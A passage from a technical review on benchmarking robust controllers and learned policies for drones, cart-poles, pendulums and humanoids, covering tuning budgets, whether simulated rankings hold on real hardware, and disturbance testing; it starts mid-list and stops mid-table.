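3. the number of completed and failed flights, with confidence intervals, before any accuracy figures;
4. the rule for accepting a solver's answer, and how often a backup controller took over;
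5. how much the forces actually applied to the drone varied, including the spread between flights;
6. what the backup controller does, and how this depends on the available thrust;
7. the distribution of computing times, and what happens when a command is late;
8. the actuator model in the simulator and in the controller.

The default sliding-mode controller illustrates the third item, since it completed all 50 of the original flights but failed in two of the 50 new ones. The list suits classical controllers. A study that includes learned policies would need to add at least the reward, the disturbances present in training and the number of training seeds.

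### Can tuning budgets ever be equal?

A defender of the older comparisons could reply that "the same tuning effort" has no clear meaning for such different methods. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policy on 200 million steps, or about 46 days of flight at 50 steps a second. Dao and colleagues tuned each of their four original controllers with 27 short simulated flights. Whether two methods received equal effort depends on whether one counts settings tried, simulated time, computer time or engineers' hours. A classical controller also benefits from work done before tuning starts, such as deriving and measuring the model. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulation suite for fixed-wing aircraft and airships, similarly notes that its classical controllers need gains derived for a particular flight condition, while its policies need one training run each from a common configuration.

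No single tuning budget is neutral. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) has a checklist item on whether all methods had the same budget and, if not, why. It also acknowledges that general advice on the budget's size is hard to give.

But the methods don't need equal amounts of data if one stops improving early. In Dao and colleagues' study, quadrupling the number of settings lowered no controller's error by more than 0.02 m, so 46 days of simulated flight would probably have been wasted on tuning eight gains. A more workable standard is to tune each method until further tuning hardly helps, and to report its score after several different amounts of tuning.

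Even this standard can mislead, because the order of two close methods can still change after both scores look flat. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to settle.

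The range of settings searched can matter more than the number tried. Dao and colleagues searched most gains from 0.6 to 1.8 times the default, but gave the sliding-mode controller's vertical gain a wider range. When they narrowed that range to match the others, the chosen gain fell from 4.01 to 2.89 m/s², and the controller's error on the new flights rose from 0.128 to 0.228 m, about the same as PID's 0.231 m. They tried the same number of settings for every method in both cases.

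A common multiplier makes the result depend on how good each default was, even though it looks even-handed. Basing the range on the expected disturbances would be better. In this test, the heaviest drone with the weakest motors needs an extra 5.5 m/s² of upward acceleration, which is beyond both ranges for the sliding-mode gain. Dao and colleagues did not try wider ranges for PID or the geometric controller, so either might still have room to improve.

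None of this justifies the comparisons that didn't give the classical controller the path ahead. That was the largest distortion Kunapuli and colleagues measured, and researchers can correct it without agreeing on budgets.

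## When a simulated ranking can be trusted on a real quadrotor

Suppose that policy A tracks a path more accurately than policy B in simulated gusts, so an engineer puts A on a real drone. That choice depends on four premises:

1. The simulated test covers the disturbances that the drone will meet.
2. The simulated drone responds to these disturbances much as the real one does.
3. Any errors in the simulated scores leave the order of the policies unchanged.
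4. The real drone has the same sensing, delays and low-level controller as the simulated one.

Most comparisons in the last section ran only in simulation, so they can be used to choose a controller for a real drone only if all four premises hold.

### Flying, predicting and ranking

"The policy transferred" can mean that it flies at all, that its real error matches the simulated one, or that several policies finish in the same order in both settings. The engineer choosing between A and B needs only the order. Let *S* be a policy's simulated error, *R* its real error and *G* = *R* − *S* the gap between them. Then A beats B on the real drone if

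$$G_A - G_B < S_B - S_A$$

If the simulated errors are 2 cm for controller A and 3 cm for controller B, and the real drone adds 5 cm to each, the predictions are badly wrong but the ranking is right. If it adds 5 cm to A and only 3 cm to B, the real errors are 7 cm and 6 cm, and the ranking reverses.

*DREAM* (2026) reports that simulation underestimated the success rates of three robot-arm policies by mostly similar amounts, generally 7 to 14 percentage points, but ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random order of three policies would be correct one time in six. By contrast, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) points out that policies may do well in reality even when the simulator is useless for choosing between them, because a better simulated score does not reliably mean a better real one.

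### What the SimpleFlight experiments establish

SimpleFlight is the training recipe behind the Crazyflie flights of Chen, Yu and colleagues. It is ordinary PPO with five choices that they found important:

- the policy observes its velocity, and its orientation as a rotation matrix;
- the critic also receives the time during training;
- the reward penalises changes between successive commands;
- the simulator uses measured values for the drone's parameters, with randomisation only where it helps;
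- each training update uses a large batch of data.

The table compares simulated and real errors on the figure of eight. The error is the average horizontal distance from the target, so it does not include errors in height.

| Lap time | Final design, simulated | Final design, flown | Variant that gives the policy the time, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0.2 cm | 1.6 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 5.5 s | 0.6 cm | 2.8 cm | 1.0 cm |
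| 3.5 s | 2.4 cm | 5.1 cm | 3.3 cm |

The real error is eight times the simulated error on the slow lap and about twice on the fast lap. The policy flies, but the simulator does not predict its error well. On the middle lap, the final design's simulated error is 0.4 cm lower than the variant's, but its error in flight differs from its simulated error by 2.2 cm. If the variant's gap between simulation and flight were 0.5 cm smaller than that, the variant would have the lower error on the real drone. Chen, Yu and colleagues give no flight results for the variant.

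They did fly two earlier learned policies on the same drone, DATT and the one from *Learning to Fly in Seconds*:

| Path | *Learning to Fly in Seconds* | DATT | SimpleFlight, 50 commands a second | SimpleFlight, 100 commands a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, slow | 9.3 cm | 5.0 cm | 3.5 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Figure of eight, normal | 18.1 cm | failed | 5.6 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Figure of eight, fast | 28.2 cm | failed | 11.4 cm | 5.1 cm |
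| Random smooth curves | 28.9 cm | 8.1 cm | 4.2 cm | 3.2 cm |
| Pentagram, slow | 10.4 cm | 5.5 cm | 3.1 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Pentagram, fast | failed | 14.6 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Zigzag | failed | 11.4 cm, with some failures | 5.3 cm | 5.2 cm |

At 100 commands a second, SimpleFlight's error was less than half that of the better competing policy on every path. Chen, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the policies came from different simulators and had different inputs and outputs. On a larger drone, a well-tuned predictive controller was more accurate than SimpleFlight on the slow figure of eight (an error of 1.1 cm against 1.4 cm) but less accurate on the fast one (11.7 cm against 7.7 cm).

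These flights are good evidence that the whole package works on hardware. They do not test whether a simulator would have ranked the packages correctly, because the study has no simulated scores for the others. The flights also had no added wind or payload, so they measure nominal performance.

In one SimpleFlight experiment, Chen, Yu and colleagues varied the batch size by changing the number of drones they simulated in parallel. Larger batches continued to lower the real error after the simulated error had levelled off, so policies that looked equally good in simulation performed differently on the real drone. They suggest that larger batches contain more varied data, which helps the policy generalise. Luck may explain part of the effect, since they flew only one policy for each batch size, picked at random from three training runs.

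### Wrong parameters and randomised ones

To test the second premise, Chen, Yu and colleagues trained policies in simulators with deliberately wrong or randomised parameters, then flew each one on the normal figure of eight. With measured values and no randomisation, the error was 2.8 cm. The other results were:

| Parameter | Measured value, varied by 10% | Measured value, varied by 30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, varied by 30% |
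|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 cm | 6.6 cm | failed | failed |
| Resistance to turning | 3.6 cm | 5.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor time constant | 4.0 cm | 5.7 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |

Randomising any parameter around its correct value made the real drone less accurate. Randomisation clearly helped only when the thrust coefficient was wrong to begin with. It did not make up for training with the wrong mass, even though the random masses ranged from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass. Randomisation can therefore fail even when the training range includes the real drone.

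This is consistent with the large gains from wide randomisation on the simulated cart-pole, where the test plants differed from the usual one. In the quadrotor experiment, by contrast, the researchers had measured the drone they were going to fly.

In an earlier study, *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) found the same dependence on the test vehicle. They trained policies that set the motor thrusts directly and flew them on three drones weighing 33, 73 and 124 g. On the lightest, the one they had modelled, the tracking error was 19 cm for a policy trained without randomisation and 20 cm for one trained with 20% randomisation. On the heaviest, the errors were 47 cm and 33 cm. Training over a very wide range of drones gave more even results (25, 24 and 35 cm) but was not the best on any of the three.

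### Delays and low-level controllers

In *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors*, Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues (2022) studied the fourth premise with 243 real flights. They trained 81 policies in simulators with different motor lags and delays, then flew each one three times around a small circle using only the drone's own sensors. Each policy commanded either the motors, the turning rates or the tilt angles. A flight counted as complete after 20 seconds.

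Fitting the simulator to about an hour of flight data gave an estimated delay of about 18 milliseconds and a motor time constant of roughly 90 to 100 milliseconds. Policies that commanded the motors flew well when the simulator had values close to these, with a median flight of the full 20 seconds, but they were the worst of the three kinds when it had no delay. Policies that commanded turning rates coped best with wrong simulator settings, because a PID controller on the drone handled the motors. Policies that commanded tilt did worst overall, but this may be because they sent only 25 commands a second, compared with 50 and 100 for the other two kinds.

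These results fit SimpleFlight's low sensitivity to the motor time constant, since its policy also commands turning rates. They are harder to reconcile with the results of Molchanov and colleagues, whose policies commanded the motors. Leaving motor lag out of training raised their tracking error only from 19 to 21 cm. A likely reason is that their drone had less delay elsewhere. Its control loop ran on board 500 times a second, and they had removed a software filter that delayed the gyroscope signal.

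The control rate can also change how good a policy appears. Halving SimpleFlight's rate to 50 commands a second roughly doubled its error on the figures of eight but made almost no difference on the fast pentagram or the zigzag. A slow radio link or computer would therefore increase the error more on some paths than on others.

An action can mean different things in a simulator and on hardware. In the cart-pole experiments of *NFQ2.0* (2025), the action is a force in simulation but a target speed on the physical cart.

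### Measuring agreement between two rankings

*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) tested the same controllers in simulation and on a Crazyflie. It compared its own policy, which receives a continually updated model of the disturbance, with two versions of DATT and two predictive controllers, each with its own way of estimating the disturbance.

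The simulated tests combined a detailed aerodynamic model with several artificial forces. The real tests used wind of 1.5 to 2.5 m/s, a hanging payload of 20% of the drone's mass, and ground effect, which is the extra lift close to a surface. These are the average position errors over all conditions, with ranks in brackets:

| Controller | Simulated | Flown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' policy | 3.8 cm (1) | 7.3 cm (1) | +3.5 cm |
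| Predictive, Fourier estimator | 4.8 cm (2) | 8.5 cm (4) | +3.6 cm |
| Predictive, L1 estimator | 9.6 cm (3) | 10.1 cm (5) | +0.5 cm |
| DATT, L1 estimator | 10.4 cm (4) | 8.1 cm (2) | −2.3 cm |
| DATT, neural estimator | 13.9 cm (5) | 8.4 cm (3) | −5.5 cm |

The best controller stayed first, but the other four changed places. Both predictive controllers beat both versions of DATT in simulation and lost to them in flight. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this agreement as one number. If *d* is the difference between a controller's two ranks and *n* the number of controllers, then, with no ties,

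$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*ρ* is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Here the rank differences, ignoring signs, are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so their squares add up to 16 and *ρ* = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Shuffling five controllers at random would give at least this much agreement 39% of the time. Strong evidence is hard to get with only five controllers. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches perfectly and four have a single pair of neighbours swapped, which gives *ρ* = 0.9. Any weaker agreement could easily be luck.

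Spearman's measure treats a swap between near-equals the same as a swap that costs the engineer a lot of accuracy. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore weights each mistake by the difference in real performance. The resulting score, the mean maximum rank violation, is

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac1n\sum_i \max_j |R_i - R_j|$$

where *j* runs over the controllers that the simulator places on the wrong side of *i*, and the maximum is zero if there are none. For the five controllers above it is 1.2 cm. Placing the Fourier version of predictive control ahead of DATT was a mistake of at most 0.3 cm. Placing the L1 version ahead was a mistake of up to 2.0 cm. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports both measures together with Pearson correlation, which checks whether the scores themselves lie near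 a straight line.

The simulator may not have caused the reversal, because the flights and the simulation used different disturbances. Zhou and colleagues also gave their own policy gentler settings for the real drone. Late commands may also have hurt the predictive controllers, as they did in the replays by Dao and colleagues. Simulating the wind and payload from the real flights would help separate these explanations.

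Molchanov and colleagues' hovering tests allow a similar check. They trained policies with different penalty weights and tested them in a simulator more detailed than the one used for training, then on a Crazyflie. For the six policies that flew in both, their results give a rank correlation between simulator and drone of about 0.5 for position error and 0.7 for tilt error. A seventh policy never took off in the detailed simulator, so using that simulator as a filter would have discarded it, yet it flew on the real drone with a position error of 14 cm, the same as three others.

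### The 2022 drone competition

The safe-learning competition at the 2022 IROS conference also produced paired results. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, report how the three finalists placed in four simulated levels and in real flight. The task was to fly a Crazyflie through a series of gates quickly and without collisions. These are the places for safety and speed:

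| Team | Simulated levels 0 and 1 | Simulated levels 2 and 3 | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ekuflie | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| H² | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rank correlation with real flight is −0.5 for both pairs of levels. Ekuflie won the harder simulated levels, which varied the drone's mass and gate positions, but came last in real flight. Its controller optimised the path during flight, and the simulator did not limit how long this could take. On the real drone, it had to fall back on a more cautious approach.

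Ekuflie's real path matched its simulated path more closely than the other teams' did. USTC's drone lagged a few seconds behind its simulated counterpart, but it was much faster than Ekuflie's and placed higher. Across these three entries, accurate path prediction did not coincide with correct ranking.

This competition provides only indirect evidence about learned policies. The finalists relied mainly on planning and optimisation, and every command passed through the same conventional controller on the drone. Three teams are also too few for a firm conclusion about the ranking.

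### Recent experiments on real cart-poles and pendulums

Simulated robustness tests fared better on a real cart-pole. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) first trained a balancing policy without randomisation. It worked on their laboratory cart and recovered from taps that tipped the pole by up to about 14 degrees. Their first swing-up policy also succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between nearly full power in opposite directions and broke a wheel in less than two seconds.

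They then smoothed the commands with a low-pass filter and trained seven more swing-up policies, with different combinations of randomised parameters and training schedules. Six of the seven swung the pole up in every undisturbed simulation, but only one worked in the laboratory. That policy ranked fifth of the six on undisturbed reward. Under the strongest simulated noise, it succeeded in all 100 episodes, while the others succeeded in between 0 and 88.

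Only the disturbed test therefore identified the right policy. This is a single case, though, and a random guess would have had a one in seven chance of being right. The choice of score also mattered, because the seventh policy had the highest average reward at every noise level but never swung the pole up.

A remedy that works on one plant can fail on another, as the low-pass filter did. When Chen, Yu and colleagues tried one on their quadrotor, the drone failed at all three speeds. A filter delays every command, and a drone correcting its path may tolerate that less well than a cart building up a swing. Xu and Tran used theirs only for the swing-up, not for balancing.

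A simulated ranking can reverse on real hardware when the sim-to-real gap differs between policies. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) found such a difference between two policies on the same cart-pole. With a recurrent policy trained with randomisation, the pole settled quickly in simulation but oscillated in reality. A second version, trained with an added constraint on its gains, behaved almost identically in both settings.

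A competition with a real double pendulum produced an even larger reversal. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) compared four learning methods for swinging two linked rods upright. The main motor drives the joint between the rods in the acrobot version and the shoulder in the pendubot version. The robustness score is the share of simulated swing-ups that succeed under noise, delay, pushes and wrong parameters.

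| Method | Acrobot, simulated robustness | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated robustness | Pendubot, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 |

MC-PILCO was the least robust in simulation but performed best on the real pendulum. However, its team retrained it on data from the real pendulum, so the policy in the last column differs from the one tested in simulation. The EvolSAC team could not attend and did no tuning on site. The table therefore shows how much access to the hardware can help, and is weaker evidence that the simulator ranked fixed policies wrongly.

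### Wind, payloads and propellers on real drones

Flight tests from 2025 and 2026 cover a wide range of disturbances. *RAPTOR* (2025), which trained one policy to fly many different quadrotors, ran the most varied tests. Its drones flew outdoors in wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s, and indoors in front of a strong fan. The researchers also hit the drones with a tool, rested the tool on top of them and loaded one with up to 1.2 kg of water bottles. When they fitted one drone with four different propellers, the policy still followed a path, although its training had never included motors with unequal thrust on the same drone.

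Vaidya and Keshavan report that a real Crazyflie's tracking error, averaged over four paths, rose from 4.5 cm in calm air to 5.7 cm in wind of up to 2.5 m/s, and also to 5.7 cm with a 5 g payload swinging on a cable. Flying close to the ground, which they also treated as a disturbance, reduced the error. At 0.75 m/s, it fell from 3.5 cm at normal height to 1.9 cm at a height of 8 cm. A simulator without ground effect would have overestimated the error in this case.

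Even in calm air, the real drone's errors on the four paths were more than twice those in simulation. The random curve had the lowest error in simulation and the highest on the real drone, although the two drones' properties were not identical. Vaidya and Keshavan tested the other controllers only in simulation, so the real flights confirm that their policy is robust but not that it is better than the others.

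Two 2026 studies test narrower sets of conditions. *WAND* flew a learned navigation policy past obstacles in wind from fixed and handheld fans, leaving spatially varying wind for later work. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* compared learned controllers on a drone carrying payloads of 0%, 7.5%, 15% and 25% of its mass at its centre. It also used weights at the end of one arm and a swinging load. Graded payloads are especially useful because researchers can use them to measure a robustness curve on hardware and compare it point by point with the simulated curve.

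For the first premise, the range of the tests matters as much as their realism. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to balance a pendulum on a moving board, using more varied board movements than the reported hardware test did. This wider range makes success on the hardware more likely, but it gives no assurance that the policy can handle a different kind of disturbance, such as a push on the pendulum.

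### Evidence that would justify each claim

To show that a policy flies under a given disturbance, researchers need repeated flights with that disturbance and a clear definition of failure. A few videos of successful flights don't show how often the policy succeeds. Ruling out a crash rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes about 60 flights without a crash. If the claim is about a training method rather than a single trained policy, the flights must also test policies from several training runs.

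To show that a simulator predicts the error, researchers should record its prediction before the flight, reproduce the measured wind or payload in the simulator, and state how large a difference they will accept. Teetaert and colleagues came close to this in calm conditions. They flew seven test controllers 30 times each, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. Repeating the test in several strengths of wind would show whether the predictions hold under disturbance.

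To show that a simulator ranks methods correctly, researchers need to test several methods, with several trained policies for each, using the same frozen policies and disturbances in simulation and on the real quadrotor. They should report the rank correlation, how much performance is lost when the simulated order is wrong, and the uncertainty in both measures. The ranking should also hold over the range of disturbances that the quadrotor is likely to meet, since the most robust method can change as disturbances get stronger.

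An engineer who cannot make all these flights could fly a few dissimilar controllers and measure how much the gap between simulation and real flight differs among them. If one controller beats another in simulation by less than that difference, its lead is not a safe basis for choosing it. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the gaps differed by up to 9.1 cm, while the best and worst controllers were only 10.1 cm apart in simulation, so almost none of the simulated ranking would have been safe to rely on without flying the drone.

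## From small control tasks to humanoids, quadrupeds and other high-dimensional robots

The ranking of methods by resistance to disturbances already changed between the cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor, so there is little reason to expect it to hold on a humanoid. This weakens the second transfer claim, that the method that resists disturbances best on a small task will also do so on a robot with many joints. Some of the physics does carry over, but the small tasks leave out other aspects of these robots.

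### The pendulum inside a humanoid

A standing humanoid is roughly a weight balanced above its feet. Let *x* be the horizontal position of its centre of mass, *z* the height of that point, and *p* the point under the soles where the floor's upward force acts. If the height stays constant, then

$$\ddot x = \omega^2 (x - p), \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{g}{z}$$

This has the same form as the linearised cart-pole equation, with *p* in place of the motor's force. The useful combination is again position plus speed divided by the rate of falling. Roboticists call it the capture point:

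$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot x}{\omega}, \qquad \dot\xi = \omega(\xi - p)$$

The robot can shift *p* by leaning on its toes or heels, but *p* can't leave the soles. Once *ξ* passes the edge of the feet, *ξ* keeps moving away, and in this model the robot falls unless it takes a step or holds on to something. The size of the feet sets the limit here, as the motor's maximum force did on the cart-pole.

A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 m above the floor has an *ω* of 3.7 per second, close to the 4 per second of Anderson's cart-pole, so the two fall at about the same rate despite the difference in joints. If the robot's soles reach 0.1 m beyond its centre of mass in the direction of a sudden push, it can absorb the push without stepping as long as its centre of mass moves at less than 0.1 × 3.7 = 0.37 m/s. That limit corresponds to an impulse of 13 N·s, or about 130 N for a tenth of a second.

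*RecoverFormer* (2026) tested pushes of that duration on a simulated Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid with 29 joints. The policy always recovered from pushes of up to 100 N. It absorbed weak pushes in place, took several steps after strong ones, and recovered from more than 68% of pushes at 250 to 300 N. These results are compatible with the estimate above, which is rough because a push on the torso also tips the body.

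In the study, the robot's peak lean rose from 7 degrees at 100 N to 20 degrees at 250 N, nearly tripling while the force grew two and a half times. These figures go against the study's claim that lean grows less than in proportion to force, which it presents as a sign of learned damping.

The distinction between matched and unmatched disturbances also applies to high-dimensional robots. A humanoid's motors drive its joints, and none connects the torso to the ground. A torque error at the knee is matched because the knee motor can cancel it, but a shove to the torso is unmatched, like a tap on the pole, and the robot has to counter it indirectly through its feet.

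Engineers already build controllers on this small model. *Hierarchical Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control for Robust Locomotion on Humanoid Robots* (2025) used a low-dimensional model to plan the steps of a real humanoid. The robot took two long steps to recover from a forward push while walking in place. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) included the capture point in the reward used to train a policy. As pushes grew stronger, the simulated robot moved from small corrections to larger ones, and at 300 N and above it braced itself with its hands. The reward encouraged this order of responses, so the result shows that the small model is a good guide for training, but not that a policy would find the same responses without such a reward.

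### What contact changes

Unlike a cart, a humanoid can respond to a push by making new contacts, and each one changes which pushes it can survive.

*iGPC* (2026) tested in simulation how much a handhold helps a humanoid that is pushed twice near a rail. It compared a policy that could grasp the rail with one that used only its legs, running 512 matched trials at each of three push strengths. When the pushes changed the robot's speed by 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, the legs-only policy fell in 40% of trials and the policy with hand support fell in 17%. At 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, the rates were 18% and 5%. These pushes are several times the 0.37 m/s that the example robot could absorb with its feet in place, so nearly all of the robustness measured here comes from making new contacts, which a cart-pole test can't measure.

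Contact also makes prediction harder. If a foot strikes the ground a few milliseconds earlier than expected, the predicted forces for those milliseconds are badly wrong. A method that relies on a smooth model may therefore do very well on the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks but fail on a walking robot.

### More disturbances than anyone can test

Suppose a plant has three uncertain parameters, such as the pole's length, the pole's mass and the cart's mass. A grid with ten values for each parameter has 10³ = 1,000 tests, which a simulator can run in an afternoon. With 20 parameters, the grid has 10²⁰ tests, which would take about 3 million years at a million tests per second.

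Researchers therefore test far fewer combinations. With 20 parameters at 10 values each, varying one parameter at a time takes 200 tests. Covering every pair takes 19,000, because there are 190 pairs with 100 combinations each. Either plan can miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters change at once, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor with a weak battery.

Random tests have a different weakness. Let a random push of unit size act on *d* variables, with every direction equally likely. The squares of its *d* components add up to 1, and on average they are equal, so the root-mean-square component in any one direction is

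$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

If pushes in one direction do most of the harm, a typical random push has about 50% of its size in that direction when there are *d* = 4 dimensions, but only 18% when *d* = 30. The chance that a random push has at least 90% of its size in the most harmful direction falls from about 1 in 50 for *d* = 4 to about 3 in a trillion for *d* = 30. A robot could therefore survive every random test and still fall when a push of the same size comes in that direction.

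How far this applies depends on the disturbance. A shove on the torso acts at one place and in one direction, however many joints the robot has, so testing a dozen directions covers the possibilities fairly well. The 30 dimensions matter when errors are spread over 30 sensors or motors. Experimenters also usually fix the noise on each sensor, not the total. The random component in the harmful direction then does not shrink as sensors are added, but an opponent with the same per-sensor limits becomes stronger, because it can push every reading in the harmful direction at once. If all *d* sensors matter equally and their effects add up, the opponent does √(3*d*) times the typical harm of uniform noise, which is 3.5 times for four sensors and 9.5 times for 30.

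*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested learned controllers for four-legged robots by searching for sequences of small disturbances that would make them fail. The controllers had coped well with sensor noise and pushes in ordinary use, but the adversarial search found low-magnitude sequences that defeated even the most robust ones. Such a search can prove that a controller has a weakness, but the controller may still have one if the search finds nothing.

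The direction of even a simple push can change which policy looks better. *HAFO* (2025) pushed a simulated humanoid in eight horizontal directions, using both constant forces and one-second pushes, and increased the force until the robot lost its balance. The policy trained for strong forces withstood more force than the other policies in most directions, but not all. *ADP* (2026) scores a humanoid by the largest impulse at which its success rate, averaged over four directions, stays above 80%. A robot that survives every push from three directions but only a quarter of those from the fourth would still meet this threshold, with an average of 81%.

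### Robust-Gymnasium: many tasks, few shared comparisons

Gu and colleagues' benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, draws its tasks from eleven sets, ranging from simple games and walking robots to robot arms, a 24-joint hand, and a humanoid with two such hands. Gu and colleagues illustrate the difference in difficulty by comparing a one-legged hopping robot, which has 11 state variables and 3 actions, with a humanoid, which has 151 state variables and 51 actions.

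In one experiment, a PPO controller trained without disturbances on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scored 5,751 when tested without noise. Random noise on its observations reduced the score to 901 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and to 616 at 0.15. The same amounts of noise on its actions reduced it to 3,790 and 3,072. Learned policies on the cart-pole, a smaller system, also resisted action disturbances better than false observations. The comparison between action and observation noise is loose on both systems, because 0.1 of a motor command is not equivalent to 0.1 radians of joint angle.

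The robust methods did not solve the problem. One of them, OMPO, did much worse on a four-legged robot when wind and gravity varied. On two robot-arm tasks where the position or colour of objects changed, RSC was steadier than two other methods. These comparisons use different methods on different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether a ranking on one system predicts the ranking on another.

### RobustRLlib: the same methods on many tasks

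Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that in October 2026 with RobustRLlib, which tests many methods under the same disturbances. Of its 273 settings, 220 change one thing at a time across several tasks, 44 examine different kinds of disturbance on the hopping robot, and nine more include combinations.

The robust methods beat the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the harshest, but this lead comes partly from the underlying learning algorithms. Chen and colleagues control for this by comparing each robust method with the algorithm it extends. The average gain is then 5.5 or 6.6 points for methods that train in a simulator, depending on the type of method, and ranges from −0.1 to 3.8 points for methods that learn from a fixed dataset. One group of dataset methods beat the standard average by 9.8 points but its own base algorithm by only 2.5, and the confidence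 interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero.

The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict its strengths. ATLA-SA trains against an opponent that falsifies observations, but on the hopping robot it did best against both observation and action disturbances. Domain randomisation did best against changed physics, which it was designed for, and also against delayed commands. ATLA-SA had the advantage of training for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO, and of using a network with a memory of the last 100 steps.

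Domain randomisation succeeded against changed physics, as it did on cart-pole, and this is one of the few findings that recur on a larger system. The ranking of the base algorithms was less consistent across tasks. Methods like SAC, which reuse old data, generally scored higher on the walking robots, while methods like PPO did better in a maze and a car race.

Chen and colleagues tested the best simulator-trained method and the best dataset-trained method under several realistic disturbances at once. Both scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances, a larger drop than any single disturbance caused.

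### When a few milliseconds matter

The hopping robot lost about two-thirds of its score when its commands arrived only 8 to 16 milliseconds late. The pendulum model alone would not predict this, because a lean of a body about a metre tall grows by about 5% in 16 milliseconds, and a simple controller can in principle balance such a pendulum with delays of over 300 milliseconds. The likely cause is the policy's learned gait, which depends on precise timing at each landing.

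Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness on a simulated G1 with 123 observations and 37 joint commands. When commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of runs. In the pendulum model, a lean grows by 35% in 80 milliseconds, which is serious but probably recoverable. The pendulum model thus gives an upper limit on the delay any controller can tolerate, but a learned policy may fail at much shorter delays.

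According to the paper, SPiDR-PPO, a method that combines robustness with safety limits, kept both its score and its survival rate high on the G1. An appendix adds that it led on both measures. If that makes it one of the two highest-scoring policies, the best survival rate was only about a quarter, which is hard to call high.

Robots that rely on cameras face disturbances that have no counterpart on a cart-pole. The two-armed robot policy that kept 0.95 of its score under changed gravity and 0.33 under blur is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them seven times as much and had almost no effect on the score. The size of an image change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, and a robustness curve for one kind of change is of little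 use for predicting the effect of another. This test used one trained model on one task, inserting a battery into a computer mouse, so the exact figures may not hold for other policies.

### Many fingers

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates piano playing with one to five robot hands, which increases the number of action dimensions from 23 to 111. For PPO, disturbing the actions and shifting the hands' starting positions hurt performance most, while changes in gravity and friction mattered less. Piano playing requires more precise positioning than cart-pole balancing, because a finger that lands a centimetre to the side plays the wrong note.

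Xu and colleagues also compared five methods on a two-handed piano piece with random errors in the actions or rewards. SAC and a variant of it kept higher scores than PPO, although on the cart-pole PPO usually resisted action disturbances at least as well as SAC. The reversal may reflect which algorithm learns the piano better even without these errors, but an engineer who chose PPO based on the cart-pole curves would have gotten lower scores on the piano piece.

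### One safety filter from cart-pole to walking robot

The most direct comparison across plant sizes comes from Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. They tested four methods on the cart-pole, the 2D quadrotor and two simulated walking robots. Their own method adds a safety filter to SAC:

1. SAC proposes an action.
2. A model learned from data predicts the next state. It adds 32 extra features to the state variables so that the plant behaves almost linearly in the enlarged set, a technique known as Koopman lifting.
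3. The filter changes the action as little as possible so that the prediction keeps a safe distance from the limit.

If *h* is the distance to the limit, positive on the safe side, the filter requires

$$h_{\text{predicted}} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_{\text{now}} + \rho$$

where *η* is 0.9 and the margin *ρ* covers 95% of the model's past errors. The limit applies to the cart's position, the drone's height or the walking robot's speed. The other methods are plain SAC, SAC with a fixed penalty for violations, and SAC with a penalty that adjusts itself. Each cell gives the share of time steps in violation, then the average safety cost per episode.

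| Task | With filter | Plain SAC | Fixed penalty | Adjusting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0%, 9.6 | 23%, 9.6 | 22%, 3.2 | 20%, 1.7 |
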